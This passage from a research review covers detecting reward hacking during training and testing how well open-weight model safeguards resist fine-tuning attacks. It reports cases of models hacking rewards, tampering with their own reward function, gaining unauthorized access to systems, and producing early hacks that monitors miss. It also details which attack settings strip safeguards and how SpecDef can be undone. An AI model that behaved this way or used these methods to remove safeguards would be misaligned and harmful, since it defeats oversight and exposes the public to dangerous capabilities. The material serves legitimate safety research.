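But a checkpoint from before the onset may already contain some hacking. Suppose the failure threshold is 50 percent and the odds of a hack grow at the earlier example's rate of r = 0.1. Twenty steps before onset, 12 percent of outputs are hacks. To get below 1 percent, the developer has to go back at least 46 steps, which leaves an average of only 46 usable steps. Developers who plan to go back to a checkpoint should therefore use a low threshold. For the same reason, SimHack's accuracy before onset was not measured on a model free of hacking.

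### Catching hacking while it is rare

A low threshold requires a way to detect rare hacks. EleutherAI tried to use importance sampling to estimate hack rates too low to observe directly. The researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning that tends to lead to a hack, let it continue, and counted how often it hacked. They then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words by itself.

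The opening words come from a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on examples of hacks. Suppose this copy writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, the original model would write it once in a million, and 4 percent of the continuations are hacks. The correction factor is the original model's rate divided by the copy's, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying 4 percent by this factor gives an estimated hack rate of 4 in a million.

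EleutherAI tested this at successive checkpoints of a 20-billion-parameter model that was gradually learning to hack, and compared the estimates with direct counts.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | over 100% | 44% |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000, which could make a dangerous run look safe. A run of 59,000 outputs, the average in *SimHack*, would contain about 270 hacks at the rate measured at checkpoint 15, but almost certainly none at the estimated rate.

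The method missed most early hacks because they didn't begin with reasoning about hacking. In 62.5 percent of the hacks at checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit" or "cheat", and EleutherAI describes the early hacks as looking accidental. By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7 percent. A monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would have the same weakness, and would work best once hacking was established.

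The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the six cases in which hacking later became common from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because eight of those ten cases came from models that had never trained on hacks. The hacking model also learned from worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, which made its progress more predictable. The trend may be worth monitoring, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to rely on it when deciding when to stop training.

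Even an accurate overall hack rate can draw attention to the wrong behaviour. In the *SimHack* runs that gave full reward to programs that passed only the printed examples, most such programs were at first ordinary wrong solutions. Programs with the expected answers written directly into the code were much rarer, but they eventually took over.

### Detectors prepared in advance

If developers know what kind of hack to expect, they can build a detector before the hack appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, started with a coding model that almost never hacked. Another model wrote examples of honest and hacked solutions, and the researchers trained a monitor on the coding model's internal activity as it read them. They tested the unchanged monitor on a later version of the coding model that had learned to hack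 over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms.

This shows that a monitor can keep working after the model changes, at least for kinds of hack that the developer anticipated. It is less clear whether it could give early warning, because the later version already hacked often. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 553 responses, so it flags at least 2.5 percent of the honest ones, which is too many for a threshold of 1 percent. Some of these alarms may still have been useful. In ten of the 14 responses, another AI found passages related to hacking, and in one the model had decided to cheat but ran out of space before writing any code.

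Ackermann and colleagues found a possible warning sign that requires no examples of hacking. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the weights change, rose at about the time a model trained against an AI judge began to hack. They caution that this signal could mislead if a flaw in the reward is so broad that the reward changes only gradually around it.

### Repeated checks and pressure to continue

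Frequent checks make it easier to stop a training run in time, but they also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64 percent. Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping lowers the chance of a false stop to below 5 percent, but delays the response by one check.

Restarting training until a run passes also selects for the failures the detector misses, even though the detector itself gets no worse. Suppose nine runs in ten hack, and the detector misses one hacking run in ten. Out of every 100 runs, ten honest ones and nine undetected hacking ones will pass, so a developer who keeps restarting with a new seed until a run passes will end up with a hacking model 47 percent of the time. Fixing the reward before restarting, as Anthropic did in February, reduces this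 risk because fewer of the new runs will hack. Checking the final model with a second test that wasn't used to decide when to stop also reduces it.

Stopping also takes time and money, and the training score is usually still rising, so it gives no reason to stop. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included reward hacking.

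Continuing to train can also be risky. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had hacked or could have hacked, to find out what its filtering had prevented. In simulations, that model attacked outside computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations, but some Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests that summer. In a later assessment of such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

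A developer can make a warning harder to ignore by deciding before training starts which result will end the run, how often to check for it and how far to roll the model back. Once the run is under way, the people deciding whether to stop can see a rising score and know what they would lose by stopping.

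## Testing how much fine-tuning removes a safeguard

Once an attacker has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't stop the training before a failure appears, as it could in its own training run. It can only attack the model before release and measure how much fine-tuning the safeguard withstands.

### Running the attack

The type of safeguard determines what the tester has to measure. If the model is supposed to refuse, the tester asks it harmful questions after the attack and scores the answers. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for such tests, uses an automated grader called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 depending on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is.

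If the model is supposed to lack dangerous knowledge, researchers commonly test it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

A multiple-choice exam can give a model credit for knowledge it doesn't have. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer earns 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Without such corrections, a model that only learned exam technique during the attack would seem to have recovered dangerous knowledge, and the safeguard's recorded time to failure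 would be too short.

The tester then fine-tunes the model many times to try to remove the safeguard, using different data and settings, because an attack that fails with one setting may succeed with another. The tester also runs the same attacks on an unprotected version of the model for comparison.

The last step is to check that the attacked model still works. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings for harmfulness alone, the model Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model this impaired may agree to any request but be unable to give useful help. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90 percent of its original exam score.

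A harmfulness score depends on both a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and its ability to answer them well. After fine-tuning attacks, Llama 3 models that Meta had trained to follow instructions mostly scored as more harmful than versions without that training, although both refused about equally often. The difference seems to come from the quality of their answers.

### TAR and simulated attacks

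In 2024, many researchers doubted that any safeguard could withstand this kind of test. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to show that progress was possible with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It is a form of adversarial training in which the attacks are themselves short training runs:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
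2. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. Measure how far the attack succeeded, and work out which change to the copy's weights would have made it less successful.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves its performance on harmless text.
5. Repeat, 750 times in the main experiments.

The change in step 4 is an approximation. Calculating exactly how the original weights affect a copy that has trained for 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the best change to the copy as the best change to the original.

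An early version of the method rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the model learned only to delay the attack. The error rose sharply for the first few steps of each simulated attack and then dropped, so the attacker recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being uncertain about the forbidden text after the attack, and this eventually blocked the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

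They then tested the finished models with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares the results for biology with those of two earlier methods for removing knowledge, LLMU and RMU.

| Defence | General knowledge | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
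| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that attackers could not remove the TAR safeguard even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They also reported that TAR lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and that it was less reliable against attacks that used some learning rates or trained only a small number of added weights.

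These weak points are easy to miss in the average after the attacks. A rise from 28.1 to 35.2 percent could mean that every attack recovered a little knowledge, or that about four of the 26 attacks recovered all of it and the others none. The second case is much worse for the defender, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Later work was less favorable to TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, saying it takes a lot of computation and is delicate. They cite two earlier retests in which it withstood fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. TAR was also the first to fail in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with BECON and RepNoise.

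Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that TAR's developers had released. The most successful attack reached a harmfulness score of roughly 0.76, compared with 0.88 on the unprotected model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the unprotected model scored 45 percent. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

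These retests don't all contradict the original paper. The 2024 paper's strongest results were for removing knowledge from a model, while Hossain and colleagues tested refusal. For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the ordinary one.

### Why outside testers report less resistance

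TAR is one example of a wider pattern. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. As far as they know, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps.

Some of this gap may come from the units. Each training step uses a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples make 2,500 steps in batches of four but only 313 in batches of 32. Hossain and colleagues count both figures in steps when they repeat the finding, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. TAR's developers claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps, so the dispute over TAR is mainly about which attacks to try and how much damage to the model is acceptable.

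The choice of attacks probably explains more of the gap. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the defence RepNoise, describes an attack that defeats RepNoise in an appendix. The researchers left this attack out of their main results to show settings "where other methods were successful". The outcome also depended on the random seed. At the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes through the attacker's data with one seed and failed within a single pass with another. A developer who reports one seed and a few settings can honestly publish a figure that an outside tester can't reproduce.

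Developers also often design defences for weaker attackers than outside testers assume. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of this with a weakened attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2 percent harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested, with or without tuning. Someone who reported only the weakened attack could accurately call Booster a success on Qwen3-8B.

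Casper and colleagues add that researchers have no common measure of an attack's size and may count it in tokens (words or parts of words), steps, compute or effort. They also find that defences which withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. A tester who requires the model to stay useful will therefore reject some defences that a developer counted as successful.

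In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined kinds of attacker they have rigorously tested against. "Withstands 500 steps of these six attacks" is less impressive than "tamper-resistant", but other people can check it. Qi and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on current defences. Outside researchers often have to do this testing because companies that release open models rarely publish such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it for harmful fine-tuning before release.

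### The worst result within a budget

TamperBench addresses the choice of attacks by trying nine on every model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. The attacks ranged from harmless fine-tuning that can weaken a safeguard by accident to deliberate training on harmful answers. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for 7,560 attempts in total. The researchers recorded the highest harmfulness score among attempts that lowered the model's exam score by no more than 10 percent.

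That worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence. One type of attack was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that type would have underestimated the risk for the other seven. Smaller searches on two larger models gave scores of 0.88 (32 billion parameters) and 0.93 (70 billion).

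The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three base models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9 percent, but average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

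The 10 percent limit on capability loss is less strict for a defence that has already damaged the model, because the attacked model is compared with the same model just before the attack. An attacked TAR model can pass the check with an exam score of about 16 percent, so its harmfulness score of 0.76 may overstate how much it could help an attacker. The check is also imprecise, because the exam used a sample of 560 questions. For a model that scores 45 percent, the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points, and sampling error alone is about two points. A search that keeps the most harmful of 40 attempts will sometimes select one that passed the check by luck. These problems are unlikely to change the main finding, because the harmfulness scores are so high across so many models.

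TamperBench doesn't measure time to failure. It measures the worst result within an attack budget, and the two can give very different impressions of the same defence. Suppose a tester tries three attack settings for up to 500 steps each and records when each model fails. (The numbers are invented.)

| Attack setting | Unprotected model fails at step | Protected model fails at step |
|---|---|---|
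| A | 10 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 400 |
| C | 30 | not within 500 |

Even the fastest attack takes six times as long against the protected model as against the unprotected one. That delay could matter to a company that sells fine-tuning by the step and watches for misuse. Comparing only the worst results within 500 steps misses the delay and makes the defence look worthless, because both models fail by then.

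Time to failure can mislead in the other direction if the tester measures it with only one setting. With setting B the delay is 385 steps, and with setting C the protected model never fails during the test. But an attacker who finds setting A needs only 60 steps. Time to failure also doesn't show how harmful the model becomes afterwards. One model might settle just above the threshold while another answers every harmful question in full.

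A tester can combine the two by testing the model at regular intervals during every attack and reporting the earliest failure across all settings. In the example, the earliest failure is at step 10 without the defence and step 60 with it, a delay of 50 steps. The tester also has to run the capability check at each interval, because otherwise the earliest failure may come from a model that has already stopped working.

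Neither measure includes the effort of finding the right setting. If only two of 40 settings work, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 14 attempts on average to find one that works. Hossain and colleagues offer the average score across malicious attacks as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. But that average uses the best setting for each attack, so it shows how many kinds of attack can work, not whether one setting in 40 succeeded or all of them did. Publishing the share of settings that succeeded would fill this gap without further testing.

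### Simulating longer attacks

TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while the real ones usually lasted 500. Simulating longer attacks is an obvious improvement, but it takes a lot of compute because TAR runs new attacks for every change it makes to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which needs less compute because it uses each simulated attack many times.

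PATCHER first attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both as it is and with that recorded change added to its weights. With δ for the recorded change and θ for the model's weights, each step reduces

½ × error(θ + δ) + ½ × error(θ),

where the error measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers in the training data. The whole cycle runs 15 times, which takes 4,500 steps of simulated attack. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

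The paper also analyses what happens when the real attack is longer than the simulated one. The defender wants to adjust the weights in the direction that would make the model safest after the real attack, but can only calculate a direction from the simulated one. For a small learning rate η, the relative error in that direction is at most about

η × [a × T_real + b × (T_real − T_sim)],

where T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the two attacks in steps. The constants a and b depend mainly on how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and defender's training objectives can change. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two lengths match. The first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack even then. So the analysis gives a reason to simulate longer attacks but no guarantee against an attacker who keeps training, and it assumes that the defender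 has the attacker's data.

The experiments mostly fit this analysis. The standard test attack lasted 2,000 steps, nearly seven times as long as the 300-step simulated attack. PATCHER gave little protection with only 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulation grew to 300 steps, and further increases helped less. The paper suggests that long simulated attacks drift from the real attack's path when the two use different data, so extra steps add less useful information.

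The researchers also varied the length of the real attack while keeping the simulation fixed. PATCHER's lead over the other defences stayed about the same as the attack grew longer. Averaged over the different lengths, attacks succeeded 40 to 51 percent less often against PATCHER than against a model with ordinary safety training, depending on the set of test questions. PATCHER made harmful answers rarer at each length tested, but these averages don't show whether it delayed failure or for how long.

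The longer attacks also reused the same examples. The standard attack used 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, so 2,000 steps in batches of four go through that set eight times. PATCHER's protection gradually weakened as the number of examples increased, and it depended heavily on where the examples came from. The table gives the share of harmful requests in one test set that the model fulfilled after the attack.

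| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Second source | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Third source | 76.1% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning on data from the third source removes most of the defence's benefit on this test set, although that attack runs for no more steps than the others. Some learning rates and training algorithms also weakened the defence. Casper and colleagues had suggested that training against a wider variety of attacks might make protection generalize better, and these results are consistent with that. A defender who has the compute for more simulation may gain more by varying the attacks than by extending them beyond 300 steps.

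The size of the benefit also depends on who judges the answers. In the main results, which use the AI model Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER reduced successful attacks from 51 to 21 percent, a cut of about 59 percent. These figures are averages over three sets of questions, with attack data from the familiar source. PATCHER also did best with each of four other AI judges, but the cut was only 22 to 27 percent, mainly because those judges marked far fewer answers from the model with ordinary safety training as harmful. When a person checked samples of Qwen3-Max's verdicts, 74 to 81 percent of the answers it had marked as harmful were in fact harmful.

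TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training in the standard test, with 91 percent of attacks succeeding on the first set of questions. That comparison may be unfair because the researchers limited TAR to 250 rounds to keep its training budget similar to the others', and they started from models with no safety training, whereas TAR is meant to strengthen an existing safeguard. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter model released by TAR's developers. It did better than ordinary safety training on two sets of questions and worse on the third.

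### Leaving out the knowledge

TAR and PATCHER modify a model after it has learned from a huge amount of general text, including any dangerous material in it. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

A list of keywords flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. A milder version used a second AI model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

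O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on expert biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, with at most 32,768 tokens per step. The filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives in every comparison but one, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences.

A second experiment suggests that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just hidden. The researchers fine-tuned the models for equally long on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Since this text taught the models nothing about the forbidden topic, any knowledge that came back must have been there already. One of the alternatives, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic after training. It quickly stopped working under this fine-tuning, while the filtered models' biology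 scores didn't change.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect by adding false biology to the training data. This seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but it often raised their scores on the biology tests before any attack. They suspect that even false texts helped the models use shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions.

Filtering still only delays the failure, at least in principle, because an attacker can teach a model what filtering removed. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training and ended after two passes through the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't show what a much longer attack would achieve.

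The cost of computing power is unlikely to stop such an attacker. The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the remaining barriers "frighteningly low". It adds that if an AI model can do the engineering for an attacker, a safeguard can do little more than make the attack more expensive.

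Filtering may make an attack harder mainly because the attacker has to find the data. Removing a refusal takes only enough examples to change the model's behaviour, since the model already has the knowledge, but an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that a good attack dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Filtering may work like prevention against an attacker without such data, since thousands of training steps on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it only delays an attacker who has the data. That delay is best measured in documents or money instead of steps. Its length is unknown because nobody has measured how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data.

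Other filtered models might not resist fine-tuning for as long. The 10,000-step figure comes from the developers, and outside testers have often found less resistance than developers reported. The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, and a more capable model might learn the missing material from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss and another in which it failed to give lasting protection for a narrower scientific topic.

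Filtering seems to help only when the safeguard is a lack of knowledge. Other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A model can learn to be rude or to comply with harmful requests without precise facts, from almost any text.

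An attacker may also be able to get around a safeguard without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it without any extra training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but every defence they tested failed when they combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt.

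How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker gains from the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues reply in part that experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and the same may be true of models. A model that knows no biology might therefore be a poor research assistant even with a search engine. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

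## How the attacker's choices change the step count

The number of steps to failure describes a model under one particular attack. If the attacker changes the learning rate, a safeguard that lasted more than 500 steps can fail in fewer than 70.

### The same model at different learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues attacked models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They trained each model on 1,020 questions from the WMDP biology test and scored it on 255 others. A run ended when the model got more than 60 percent right, when its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled, or after three passes through the training questions. With six questions per batch, three passes take 510 steps.

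The table gives the average number of steps over three random seeds. Percentages in brackets are final scores for models that never reached 60 percent.

| Model | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
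| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The test stopped at 510 steps, so the entries marked "over 510", which the paper prints as 510, are censored. At ten times the lowest learning rate, the model protected by TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, needed only about 66 steps.

The three censored entries also cover very different outcomes. TAR's score barely moved, while RMU's rose to 55.8 percent, above the unprotected model's score before the attack. If failure meant regaining the original model's score, RMU would have failed within the steps tested at every learning rate, while TAR would still not have failed under the slowest attack. Even the unprotected model has to improve to reach the 60 percent threshold, and some of that improvement may be in test-taking skill, since the training questions come from the same test.

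TAR's survival at the lowest learning rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of each run. If it then fell in a straight line to zero, as is usual, the 510 steps add up to about 255 steps at the full rate. At ten times the rate, the 66 steps that broke TAR add up to about 41 full steps, which could move the weights roughly as far as 410 full steps at the lowest rate. By this measure, the attack that TAR survived was about 40 percent weaker than the one that broke it. The measure is only a rough guide, because RMU reached 60 percent at the higher rate after the equivalent of about 90 full steps at the lowest rate, yet 255 were not enough when the attack used the lowest rate itself.

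An attacker would use whichever learning rate makes a model fail soonest. Measured this way, TAR lasted 66 steps and the unprotected model lasted 10, a delay of 56 steps. The delay was about 20 steps for RepNoise and 13 for RMU. The recorded times appear to come from checks every ten steps, so the smaller delays are barely measurable.

### Unfinished and broken runs

Some averages in the paper mix finished and unfinished runs. For GradDiff, another method of removing knowledge, the results table lists an average of 223 steps at a rate of 0.000005, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that reached 60 percent near step 80 and a third that never did and was counted as 510. The median would then be about 80, far below the average.

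The paper's own defence, SpecDef, is listed at 10 steps at every learning rate, the lowest entry in the table. Every run ended because the model's perplexity had doubled, not because the model had recovered, and its biology score was still below 20 percent. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defender because an attacker wants a working model, but a ranking by step count alone would put SpecDef last.

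### Different data and training algorithms

Which of two defences lasts longer can depend on the attacker's data. In the biology test, at a learning rate of 0.00001, TAR lasted 66 steps and RepNoise lasted 30. Rosati and colleagues also trained models on harmful questions and answers, and stopped when a classifier flagged more than 60 percent of a model's answers as harmful. In that test, RepNoise lasted 130 steps and TAR lasted 76. An unprotected model lasted 63, so TAR added only about 13. The comparison is approximate because the defences started from different versions of Llama.

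The training algorithm also affects the step count. Most of the experiments used AdamW, a standard choice, and RepNoise delayed recovery by more than 400 steps under it. With AdaHessian, which also estimates the curvature of the error, the RepNoise model relearned the biology faster than the unprotected model, taking about 65 steps instead of 146 at the lowest learning rate. Each figure comes from only two or three runs.

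Batch size changed the step count for the model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data. With 6 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.00001, the model did not reach 60 percent within 510 steps. With about 160 examples per step, it reached 60 percent in around 200 steps. If each step is one update to the weights, the second attack took fewer steps but used about 32,000 examples, roughly ten times as many as the first.

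These times are far below the 10,000 training steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their filtered models, but the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on expert texts, while Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test used to score the model, and the filtered model already scored 40.8 percent on that test before the attack.

### How curvature affects training speed

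Rosati and colleagues explain training speed through the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss is like the height of a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights. Each training step moves downhill by the slope times the learning rate. In a narrow valley with steep walls, a large step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side. The learning rate must therefore be small, which slows progress along the valley's gently sloping floor.

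Suppose the curvature is 10 across the valley and 1 along its floor. A learning rate of 1/10 is safe, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance along the floor. Cutting that distance to 1 percent of its starting value takes 44 steps. If the curvature across the valley is 100, the learning rate has to fall to about 1/100, and the same reduction takes 459 steps.

The general formulas use two quantities. L is an upper limit on the curvature, and D is the distance from the starting weights to the weights where training would settle. For ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L, the slope is guaranteed to fall to a chosen small value s at some point within

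k = (L × D / s)² steps.

If the loss is shaped like a bowl, a faster method devised by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest possible loss after

k = D × √(2L / ε) − 1 steps.

Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the first formula's result by 10,000 and the second's by about 10. Both formulas give an upper limit on training time, and a particular run may finish much sooner. Because a higher L doesn't guarantee a delay for any one model, the experiments are still necessary.

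Under these formulas, a defender could slow an attacker by increasing D, but a pretrained model usually starts close to weights that suit a new task, and earlier attempts to move it further away did not work well. Trapping training in a poor solution is also difficult, because such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape. Rosati and colleagues therefore chose to raise L.

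The older defences don't seem to work this way. Rosati and colleagues found no sign of increased curvature in the defended models' weights. The evidence fits a different explanation, that these defences leave the model in a region where the loss is nearly flat in the directions the attacker needs. Small steps achieve little there, which would help explain why higher learning rates defeat the defences so easily. The paper also reports an attack based on this explanation. It cut the number of steps needed against RepNoise from more than 510 to about 26, and against the unprotected model from 100 to 20.

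### Raising curvature without changing the answers

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, greatly increases the largest of these stretches in a few layers. After each of these layers, it adds another that shrinks the same directions by the same amount, so the model's outputs stay the same.

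A layer with a single weight shows why this disrupts training. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef could replace it with one layer that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001, so an input of 1 still produces 2. But a training step that adds 0.001 to the second weight now changes the output by 20, whereas the same step in the original layer would change it by 0.001. At ordinary learning rates, the updates are now far too large, and the model soon produces nonsense.

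In the main tests, SpecDef multiplied the 25 largest stretches in each of five randomly chosen layers. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack on the biology model ended in collapse within about 20 steps, at all five learning rates. The defence takes seconds to apply, and the protected model's scores on general exams changed by at most about one percentage point.

A SpecDef multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes each step more effective without making training unstable. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 to a RepNoise model, the number of steps needed to produce harmful answers at the lowest learning rate fell from more than 2,597 to about 40.

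SpecDef also blocks harmless training. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes it as a lock against training on any later task. A developer who publishes weights so that others can adapt them would lose much of the benefit of publishing them.

### What an informed attacker can restore

Rosati and colleagues prove that raising curvature can't give lasting protection against an attacker who knows about it. They first show that a defence can raise curvature without limit, while keeping the model's outputs the same, only by changing the weight matrices. They then show that an attacker can undo such a change by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size.

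If M is the largest stretch in the protected model, an attacker who makes the model k times as large can reduce the largest stretch to the kth root of M. For M = 1,000,000, doubling the model reduces the largest stretch to 1,000, and tripling the model reduces it to 100. This favours the attacker, because a defender who squares M only doubles the model size the attacker needs to reach a given stretch.

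The researchers tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. Without protection, an attacker could remove its refusals within 10 steps. At the highest multiplier they tried, 10 million, undoing SpecDef made the model about ten times as large. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The delay would seem to vanish if measured in steps, but each step took nearly three times as long. SpecDef also burdened honest users, because protecting every layer had already more than doubled the model's size.

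The proof assumes that the network consists of weight layers separated by simple functions that don't greatly amplify their inputs, and that the training data stays within a limited range. Rosati and colleagues argue that common language and image models meet similar conditions. The attacker also has to know that the defender has altered the curvature and have the resources for the larger model.

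The theorem's scope is less clear. The main text applies it to any method that makes harmful training take as long as possible. But according to the appendix, the older defences showed no raised curvature, and the theory "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The narrower reading fits the proof better. Under that reading, the theorem does not cover TAR and RepNoise, although both failed in the experiments. It does not cover filtering either, because filtering removes knowledge from the training data instead of reshaping the weights afterwards.

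Rosati and colleagues suggest that stronger guarantees might come from encryption or from hardware that checks what it is running. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes similar ideas, such as encrypted weights that run only after authorized decryption. It calls them promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

### Accidental and determined removal

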